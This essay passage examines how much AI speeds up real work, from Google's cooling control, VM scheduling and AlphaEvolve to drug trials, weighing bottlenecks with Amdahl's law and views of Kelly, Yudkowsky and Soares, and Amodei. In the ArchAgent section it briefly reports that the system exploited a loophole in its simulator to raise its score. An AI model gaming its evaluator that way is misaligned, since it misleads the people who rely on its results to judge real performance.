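*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended settings to Google's operators. DeepMind trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power use and pump speeds, to predict the average PUE that given settings would produce. Two more groups of networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could rule out settings that saved energy but broke the plant's operating limits. At one live data centre, PUE dropped sharply when the team turned the recommendations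 on and rose again when the team turned them off. The energy used for cooling fell by 40%.

The operators found that checking and applying the recommendations took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains that every five minutes the system takes a snapshot of the sensor readings, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one that would use the least energy within the safety limits. It discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate list of limits, and operators can return to the old rules at any time.

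These safeguards limited the savings, which averaged about 30%, because DeepMind kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used. The system still surprised the operators, for instance by using winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

### What the 15% cut refers to

Evans and Gao give a second figure, 15%, which is a cut in the PUE overhead, not in the data centre's total energy. A 15% cut in PUE itself would have been impossible at an efficient site, because it would take a PUE of 1.12 down to 0.95, and a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it.

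At an illustrative PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut in the overhead of 0.12 removes 0.018, which lowers the total to 1.102, a saving of 1.6%. The two published figures also imply that cooling made up about three eighths of the overhead, since a 40% cut in cooling energy reduced the overhead by 15%. Better cooling settings don't reduce the rest, such as electrical losses.

The same cut is worth more in a less efficient building:

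| PUE | Total energy saved by a 15% cut in overhead | Total energy saved if all overhead disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 (industry average) | 5.3% | 35% |
| 1.12 (illustrative) | 1.6% | 11% |
| 1.09 (Google's average) | 1.2% | 8% |

The industry average in the table comes from a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, which Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* cites alongside the company's 2025 average. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists the company's figures by quarter and campus. Its twelve-month average has stayed at 1.09 or 1.10 since 2022. In 2025 the quarterly figure rose from 1.08 in winter to 1.11 in summer. That difference is more than twice as large as the effect of a 15% cut in overhead. Even a perfect cooling controller could save Google only a few per cent of its total energy.

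### Trials in commercial buildings

Turning a system on and off a few times is a weak test because weather and demand change from day to day. DeepMind and Google ran a better test with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Their AI controller and Trane's rule-based one ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

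The AI controller used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the other building. These savings are well below the 40% reported in 2016, but Trane had tuned its own controllers just before the trials. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant, where nobody has done such tuning. The savings also shrank in hot weather and at high demand, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves the controller few choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from two field experiments and not from a broad, lasting rollout.

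More recent results vary widely. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, cite a 2025 trial in a working data centre that saved 14% to 21%. They also built a computer model of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and checked it against a year of readings. Frontier's pumps ran at fixed seasonal speeds and moved, on average, 2.9 times as much water as safe cooling required. Pump power in such a loop rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so cutting the flow by 10% saves about 27% of the pump's energy. In the model, better flow rates and water temperatures saved 30.1%, or 27.8% with limits on how quickly the equipment could change.

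Jadhav and Liu found those savings with a standard optimisation method from 1988. The method needed a good model of the plant, but not general AI or unusual computing speed. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) also tested AI controllers on a model of a data centre. A controller for the air-handling units saved about 3% compared with the existing rules, and adding control of the chilled water raised the saving to about 4%.

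| Where | Type of test | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| One Google data centre, 2016 | Live, turned on and off | 40% of cooling energy |
| Several Google data centres, 2018 | Live | About 30% on average |
| University campus, Luo and colleagues | Live, alternate days | 9% of chiller-plant energy |
| Mixed-use building, Luo and colleagues | Live, alternate days | 13% of chiller-plant energy |
| Production data centre, 2025 | Live | 14–21% |
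| *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* | Computer model | 3–4% |
| Frontier, Jadhav and Liu | Computer model | 27.8% |

The rows have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, Frontier's fixed pump speeds left far more waste to remove than Trane's newly tuned rules did.

### Why faster thinking adds little to cooling

The controller in Luo and colleagues' trials had one minute in every five to choose its next settings. If it had chosen instantly, the plant would have received each new setting a minute earlier but responded no faster. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. Operators can change the order in which chillers switch on and off only every few weeks, so Luo and colleagues left that decision out of the trials.

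A faster computer could instead use the minute to consider more options. The controller chose values for 12 settings and scored about 100,000 combinations each time. If each setting had ten possible values, there would be 10^12 combinations. A computer ten million times faster, which is Bostrom's ratio, could score all of them in the same minute.

But the scores are only predictions. The plant produces one record every five minutes, so a month of operation gives around 10,000 training examples. A network trained on so little data will underestimate the energy use of some combinations, and a search through all 10^12 would tend to pick those. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by penalising combinations on which their networks disagreed.

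Old records were of limited use because the rule-based controllers had repeated the same settings so often that the networks learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and not from the settings. The AI controller therefore had to try different settings on the real plant to learn their effects. The facility managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks, although it gained only 300 records a day.

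Some cooling systems allow faster learning. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) found in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* that a system with little prior knowledge could safely control the temperature and airflow on a Google server floor after a few hours of exploration. It still needed those hours to measure how the equipment responded.

### Scheduling as a packing problem

Scheduling works on a much shorter timescale than cooling. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines (VMs), which behave like separate computers but share physical machines called hosts. For each request, Google's scheduling software, Borg, has to find a host with enough free processors, memory and storage. This is like packing boxes, except that the items arrive one at a time and leave at unknown times. Poor packing wastes resources, because when a host runs out of memory, nobody can use its remaining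 processors.

*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) notes that packing VMs onto hosts is NP-hard, so every known method that always finds the best packing takes time that grows explosively with the size of the problem. As with Levinthal's search through protein shapes, extra speed barely helps. With ten hosts, a computer ten million times faster could check every assignment for only seven more VMs in the same time. Practical schedulers instead use rules that quickly find a good packing.

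Scheduling decisions have to be quick because each cluster of machines receives 10 to 100 requests a second. A scheduler that handled them one at a time would have 10 to 100 milliseconds for each. A person could not keep up, and neither could a language model that reasoned about every request. At 43 tokens a second, it would write at most about four tokens before the next request arrived. A general AI would have to write a program to make the decisions, as human engineers do.

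### How LAVA re-predicts lifetimes

A scheduler can pack virtual machines (VMs) onto hosts better if it knows how long each will run. Although 88% of VMs last less than an hour, the rest use 98% of the resources. One long-running VM can keep an otherwise empty host occupied for months. Google needs empty hosts for very large VMs and for software updates, and it can switch other empty hosts to a low-power mode.

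Earlier systems predicted a VM's lifetime once, when it started. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of labelling a long-lived VM as short-lived, and the scheduler puts 70 supposedly short-lived VMs on one host. Ling and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one mistake is then

1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 51%

so even a model that is right 99% of the time will often tie up a host.

Google's newer method updates its prediction of a VM's lifetime as the VM runs. For one type of VM, the expected lifetime at the start is 0.2 days. If the VM is still running after a day, the expected remaining time rises to four days, and after a week it rises to ten. The estimate rises because most VMs are short-lived, and the longer a VM has lasted, the less likely it is to be one of them.

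Google built three scheduling methods on these updated predictions. The first, NILAS, groups VMs that are likely to finish at about the same time. The second, LAVA, which gives the project its name, fills the gaps beside a long-running VM with others expected to last no more than a tenth as long, so that a wrong prediction is less likely to keep the host busy. When Google needs to empty a host, the third method, LARS, starts by moving the VMs expected to run longest, and some of the others finish before they need to be moved.

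Low latency makes the updates possible. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, report that the model typically makes a prediction in 9 microseconds, 780 times faster than a comparable older system that ran on separate servers. Updating 100 predictions one after another therefore takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The older system would take about 0.7 seconds, far too long for a cluster that receives 10 to 100 requests a second. Google's engineers achieved this gain without needing faster chips by building a small model made of decision trees directly into the scheduler, which removed the trip to another server.

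NILAS has been running in Google's data centres since early 2024. The team tested it in some groups of hosts by using it on only half of each group, and in others by comparing the results with a forecast of what would have happened without it. The share of empty hosts rose by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points, and each point typically equals 1% of a cluster's capacity. The results for the other two methods come from simulations, in which LAVA added about 0.4 points to the NILAS gain and LARS avoided about 4.5% of moves between hosts.

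More accurate lifetime predictions would help more than a better packing rule. In simulations of 24 groups of hosts, NILAS increased the share of empty hosts by 6.1 percentage points with its real predictions and by 9.5 with perfect ones. The 3.4-point difference is more than eight times what LAVA added. Some lifetimes depend on customers' later decisions, which faster computing cannot reveal in advance.

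### AlphaEvolve's loop

The rules that schedulers follow are themselves programs, and AI can now help to write them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves a program by repeatedly changing and testing it:

1. Engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator, a piece of code that scores each version.
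2. AlphaEvolve picks several earlier versions from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version. Small, quick tests come first, so that faulty versions don't waste time on longer ones.
5. The database stores the results, keeping a variety of good versions as well as the best, and the loop starts again.

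AlphaEvolve makes many attempts at a problem, tests them with a checker, and builds each attempt on earlier ones. The original system used two versions of Gemini, a fast one that produced many ideas and a stronger, slower one that produced fewer but better ideas. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of better ones. In one test, a small model alone gave worse results than the full system.

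AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a program can score the solutions. Novikov and colleagues say this rules out tasks that need manual experiments.

### A scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of capacity

An early version of AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to rank the machines that could take a new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule it found is

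score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs two processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with eight free cores and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.25 and the score is −2.5. On a machine with four free cores and 32 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.125, and the score is about −4.9. Borg would choose the first machine. On the second, the job would leave only two free cores to use the remaining 28 gigabytes of memory.

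The team developed the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on recent ones that AlphaEvolve had not seen. Google then introduced the rule everywhere and confirmed by measurement that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, equivalent to 7,000 machines in a hypothetical fleet of a million. The rule takes only a few arithmetic operations to apply. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read it and partly because it performed better.

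### Faster training for Gemini

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, and its speed depends on how it divides each matrix into blocks. AlphaEvolve's method of choosing the blocks made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain to the part of a job that gets faster, shows how the two figures fit together. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its old time, a saving of nearly 19%. If p is the kernel's share of the training time, then

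p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so p ≈ 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

The saving in engineers' time is less certain. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of work with days of automated experiments, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks of work. Depending on which is right, the work was anywhere from a few to tens of times faster.

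### Cache policies in two days

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need again. When it is full, a replacement policy decides what to remove. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, compared with months of intensive human work. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that found them, which was built on AlphaEvolve. In simulations using records of Google's own workloads, the system's policy let a processor complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier design. The months of human work are an estimate of how long people would need to design a policy specifically for such workloads.

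Progress was much slower on SPEC 2006, a set of test programs that designers have studied for years, leaving fewer improvements to find. ArchAgent needed 18 days to gain 0.9%, about as much as the previous best design had gained. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this was three to five times faster than people had managed. A separate system, *Agentic Architect* (2026), improved on the same earlier design by only about 0.5%.

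Slow tests also limited ArchAgent. A full simulation of one program on a single processor core can take more than 12 hours, and some four-core simulations take two to four days. The simulator cannot split one run among several processors. At 12 hours each, only 36 tests could run one after another in 18 days, however quickly the AI wrote the next version. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran many simulations in parallel and used runs a tenth as long for most of the search. Some policies that did well in the short runs did worse in the full ones, so the team had to retest the best candidates at full length.

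A fast search can also exploit mistakes in its evaluator. ArchAgent found a loophole in the simulator and used it to raise its score. The language models sometimes did not follow instructions and proposed designs that were unrealistic to build in hardware. People had to inspect the final candidates, and a faster model does not shorten that inspection.

### The value of small percentages

S&P Global (2026) reports that Google's data centres used 42 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 38.4% more than the year before, so even a 1% cut would save 420 gigawatt-hours a year. At a PUE of 1.09, cutting overhead by 15% would save about 520 gigawatt-hours a year, though at the 2025 pace, growth in Google's electricity use would offset that saving in about 16 days.

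Most of the evidence for such gains comes from companies that benefit from good results. Google employees wrote or co-wrote nearly all the reports of live tests described here. The reports differ in quality. Luo and colleagues and the LAVA team explain how they made their comparisons, but Jadhav and Liu note that the 40% figure from 2016 drew criticism because outsiders could not reproduce it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evidence from working data centres has not kept up with the growing sophistication of the methods.

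When an improvement stays in use for years, finding it sooner is worth less than the improvement itself. If AI finds a scheduling rule in two days instead of two months, Google gets about two extra months of the 0.7% saving, but the daily saving is the same. Fast development matters more when a program needs frequent retuning or a separate version for each use. ArchAgent tuned one of its cache policies separately for each program in SPEC 2006, which would take people a great deal of work. The tuned policy beat the best earlier design by 2.4% on average.

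## How waiting for experiments limits the gain

A single full simulation could take ArchAgent half a day or more. Experiments on cells, animals and patients can take weeks or years, and writers on AI disagree about how much a fast-thinking AI could shorten that wait.

### Three views of the wait

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he criticises a scenario in which a superhuman AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly argues that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading every published paper and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. New data require experiments, which take days, months or years on living things. Even physicists a thousand times smarter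 would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulating a cell would not avoid the wait, because researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, whose processes take time. Kelly still expects AI to speed up science, perhaps a great deal, but gives no figure.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. But they argue that thinking can partly replace experiments, because a fast mind could:

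- find the answer in old observations;
- devise a quicker test that is just as reliable;
- run many quick, less reliable tests side by side;
- combine many tests into one and untangle the results;
- build something that experiments faster, such as a single bacterium engineered to make every drug on a list;
- design a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, and skip the tests.

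They conclude that the need for experiments is probably a much weaker limit than it seems. They give no figure either.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does give one. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would hold it back:

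- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed pace and many experiments build on earlier ones;
- missing data;
- complexity, including chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead;
- human constraints, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei nevertheless expects such an AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup. He thinks the AI would gradually find ways round most of the limits, though not the laws of physics.

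### What old data can settle

How much a mind can learn without new experiments depends on what the existing results already imply. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two theories, A and B, and a set of results D,

odds of A over B after D = odds before D × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

where P(D|A) is the probability of seeing those results if A is true. If both theories predict every past result equally well, the last fraction is one, and no amount of thinking about those results will separate them. Amodei describes particle physics this way, with many ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. A fast mind could still work out where the theories disagree and which experiment to run next.

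Yudkowsky and Soares choose an example where old data already favoured one theory. In 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by measuring how the sun bent starlight during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse, because general relativity already explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

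They put the wait at eight years, apparently counting from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of the bending. That prediction was half the correct size. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the effect, so the history supports their point about thought.

Einstein's explanation of the drift in Mercury's orbit is weaker evidence about biology than about physics. He relied on more than a century of observations, from which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had identified the drift in 1859. General relativity also has almost no adjustable parts, so matching a single number could be strong evidence for it. An explanation of how a cell ages would involve thousands of interacting molecules, and many rival explanations could fit the same results.

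Kelly is probably right that existing data don't contain a full account of ageing, but they contain parts of one. Kosmos proposed why certain neurons deteriorate with age without a new experiment, although someone still has to test the idea. Mathematical proofs need no experiments, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins from public archives that laboratories had spent decades filling.

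### Faster tests and parallel tests

Testing compounds in groups can save a lot of time. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium and that each test takes a week. A laboratory could test half the compounds together, then half of whichever group contains the active compound, and so on, which would take ten weeks. Or it could give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit position, each containing every compound with a 1 in that position. All ten mixtures can be tested in the same week. The active compound's number has a 1 in the positions whose mixtures kill the bacterium and a 0 in the others.

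Testing many compounds together reduces waiting but takes more planning and interpretation, which a fast mind can do quickly. The method becomes harder if several compounds are active or if some cancel others out, and no patient could take 500 drugs at once. The suggestion of building something to allow for ten different guesses has the same weakness in medicine. It suits satellites better, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that GPS satellites carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

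Many quick tests can replace a slow one only if they don't all share the same bias. For example, running a thousand tests on mouse cells doesn't correct for the differences between mouse and human cells.

Switching to a faster organism has a similar drawback. Some bacteria double in number every 20 minutes, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day. Growing a billion cells from one takes 30 doublings, or ten hours for the bacteria and about a month for the human cells. The bacteria may be ideal for manufacturing a drug, but tests on them cannot show how a human liver will handle it.

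Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing a bottleneck as they worked. The project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they worked on average at least 5.5 times as fast in those two years as in the first eleven.

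The whole project was still only 1.15 times faster than planned, because developing those methods took most of the 13 years. A fast mind might have developed them much sooner. But reading DNA is largely parallel work, since laboratories can read different stretches at the same time. The project shows that people can greatly speed up measurement, but it provides little evidence about experiments where the measurement is quick and most of the time is spent waiting for the body to respond.

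### Amdahl's law in drug development

Drug development is a good test because the lengths of its stages are well documented. After discovery and preclinical work (tests in the laboratory and on animals), a drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III checks this in larger groups. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives average durations from Paul and colleagues. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives newer figures, for 2011 to 2020, but only from phase I onwards. The second column below therefore uses the older figures for the first two stages.

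| Stage | Older figures (years) | With newer trial figures (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Preclinical work | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Review (and launch, in the older figures) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Total | 13.5 | 16.0 |

By Amdahl's law, AI can make a process ten times faster only if it can eliminate at least 90% of the time the process takes, or speed up about 91% of it a hundredfold. On the older figures, a tenfold gain would leave 16 months for the whole process, but the trials alone take six and a half years.

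| What changes | Speedup, older figures | Speedup, newer trial figures |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery becomes 10 times faster | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Discovery and preclinical work take no time | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Review and launch take no time either | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Trials also take half as long | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Trials take 2.9 years in total, and nothing else takes any time | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Trials take one year in total, and nothing else takes any time | 13.5 | 16 |

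The 2.9 years in the table is how long the cancer drug adagrasib took from its first trial to its application for approval, as *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports. The median for new drugs for rare diseases was 7.2 years. If every drug moved through trials as fast as adagrasib and an AI did the rest instantly, the gain would still be only about fivefold.

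### Which parts of a trial could shrink

Much of the time in clinical trials is spent on organisation, such as recruiting patients, rather than on biological processes. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at the research company IQVIA, reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. If each of three successive trials took that long to enrol, recruitment alone would take about four years. Companies also lose time between trials while they decide what to do next, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps had grown by three months. AI could plausibly shorten the gaps, find suitable patients and prepare documents for regulators.

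Clinical trials limit how much faster computation can speed up the development of rentosertib, a drug meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first phase III patient in September 2026. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, because the trial measures how much lung capacity people lose in a year. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well. Removing everything except the year of treatment would make this stage three to four times faster. Faster thinking alone could not shorten it further, but a quicker measure of lung damage might if regulators trusted it.

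Amodei blames much of the length of trials on weak drugs. The arithmetic supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the average benefit and σ is how much patients normally vary. A drug whose benefit is half of σ needs 64 patients per group, while one with a benefit of a tenth of σ needs 1,600. Better drugs therefore need far fewer patients, which shortens recruitment.

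They do not always need less time per patient. Amodei points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months and could arguably have approved in about two. But in a pandemic many volunteers are exposed to the virus within weeks, so the difference between vaccine and placebo appears quickly, whereas ageing takes decades. Amodei suggests that reliable biological markers of ageing could replace much of that wait. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six such markers, known as ageing clocks. Researchers would still have to show that a drug that lowers biological age on these clocks also helps people live longer or stay healthier, and that takes calendar time, as Kelly argues.

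### Does a tenfold gain in biology add up?

Amodei bases his tenfold estimate on discoveries more than on drugs. He thinks that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, made about once a year. Few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

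The long delays before trials fit this argument. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years between the start of a new technology and the first approved drug based on it, with trials taking about eight of those years. Removing all the time before trials would make the process 4.5 times faster. A tenfold gain would require the whole process to take 3.6 years. Amodei expects that the delay from trials could fall to about a year for each drug, which would leave 2.6 years for work that now takes about 28. His forecast is consistent, but it requires research to become about eleven times faster and trials about eight times faster.

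Discovering more drugs in parallel cannot make up for the time each trial takes. If AI systems discovered ten times as many drugs starting tomorrow and trials still took ten years, approvals would eventually rise tenfold, but none of the extra drugs would reach patients in the first decade.

Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments and designs would have to work the first time. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable. The objection is fair, but it is not evidence that any particular bottleneck can be avoided.

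### AI-designed drugs in trials

So far, AI has shortened the early stages of drug development. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that rentosertib took about 18 months from choosing the target to refining the molecule, compared with the usual four to five years. It entered phase I in 2021. If it is approved in 2029 or 2030, the saving of about three years will have made the whole process roughly 1.3 times faster, close to the prediction in the table.

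Rentosertib's early results are encouraging but come from few patients. In a 12-week trial with 71 people, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The phase III trial aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China.

Across all AI-discovered drugs, the gains are clearest in phase I. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* cites counts by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase I but only 4 of 10 in phase II, about the normal rate for the industry. With only ten drugs, the true phase II rate could be from about 12% to 74%. More recently, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes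 at small companies had a phase I success rate of 75%, well above that of their peers, but did no better than them in phase II. Too few of these programmes had completed phase III to judge their success there.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules but not yet better at choosing targets. Even the phase I advantage is disputed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

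A higher phase I success rate would still help. About 7.9% of drugs that enter phase I eventually win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. If phase I success rose from 52%, the middle of the usual range, to 75% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would be about 11%. A company would then need about nine candidates for each approved drug instead of 13, though each successful drug would take just as long to reach approval.

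Companies could also run more trials at once instead of waiting for one to fail before starting the next. At a success rate of 7.9%, 28 independent candidates would give a 90% chance of at least one approval. But 28 drugs that rely on the same mistaken idea about a disease will probably fail together, and the trials would compete for patients, who are already hard to find.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the AI-designed drug closest to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, expects a decision from the US regulator in the first quarter of 2027. Both drugs block the same protein, so zasocitinib is evidence that AI can help design a better molecule for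 a known target. Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose the target, because nobody had previously linked its target, TNIK, to fibrosis.

Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics's AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit.

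Isomorphic Labs, whose IsoDDE predicts in seconds how drugs bind, had not announced a clinical trial by mid-November 2026, five years after the company's launch. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had promised AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). When the company raised $5 billion on 17 November, it described positive preclinical results that were "setting the stage for clinical entry". It did not say which drug it would test first or when (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

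The industry as a whole has not become faster either. Clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 in 2025, matching its previous peak in 2022. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives the 10 years as a median. Most of those drugs entered trials long before current AI systems existed, so the figure shows that any improvement from AI will be slow to appear, but not that AI cannot bring one.

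### Automated laboratories

Robots can remove some of the delay before trials. They work through the night and run many experiments side by side, and Amodei expects AI to direct them. But if ten week-long experiments each depend on the result of the one before, a robot still needs ten weeks to run them.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California uses robots to mix powders, heat them and analyse the products. In 2023 its team reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, more than two a day. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought the automated analysis had often mistaken known compounds with a disordered arrangement of atoms for new, ordered ones. The chemists did not dispute the robots' speed, but examining what the robots had made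 took specialists far longer than 17 days.

### The economists' weak-link model

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In a weak-link model, production requires many tasks, and doing one of them extremely well cannot make up for doing another badly. A simple version is

output = 1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + ... )

where each s is a task's share of the work and each x is how productive people or machines are at it. This is Amdahl's law with more than two parts.

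Jones gives research as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to US history. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, a gap that compounds to more than fourfold over 50 years. The benefit of automating tasks therefore grows over time. They estimate that automation produced around half of past growth, according to a summary by Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

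The model's forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a result in which output is only 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% of extra growth a year. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in under six years. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30%, mainly because they think automation will arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

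The model does not show in advance which links will stay weak. In drug development, the evidence suggests they will be phase II and the length of trials. ProMarket argues that designing molecules was never the main constraint, and that AI could achieve more by finding out which targets cause disease. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a fast mind to work on that problem.

### Where the three views part

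All three accept that some experiments are necessary and that AI will speed up science. They disagree most clearly about how much can be learned from existing data. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI should become much better at choosing targets without waiting for new kinds of data, and the phase II success rate should rise well above 40%. If Kelly is right, the rate should stay near 40% until people run many more experiments. About 50 completed phase II trials, five times as many as Jayatunga and colleagues had, would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 40%.

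They also differ on whether quick tests can replace slow ones. Ageing clocks offer a direct way to find out. If drugs that turn back the clocks also reduce deaths and disease in long trials, later researchers could rely on the clocks and save decades. If the drugs don't, then for ageing, the problem Kelly chose, his point about the slow pace of living things will hold.

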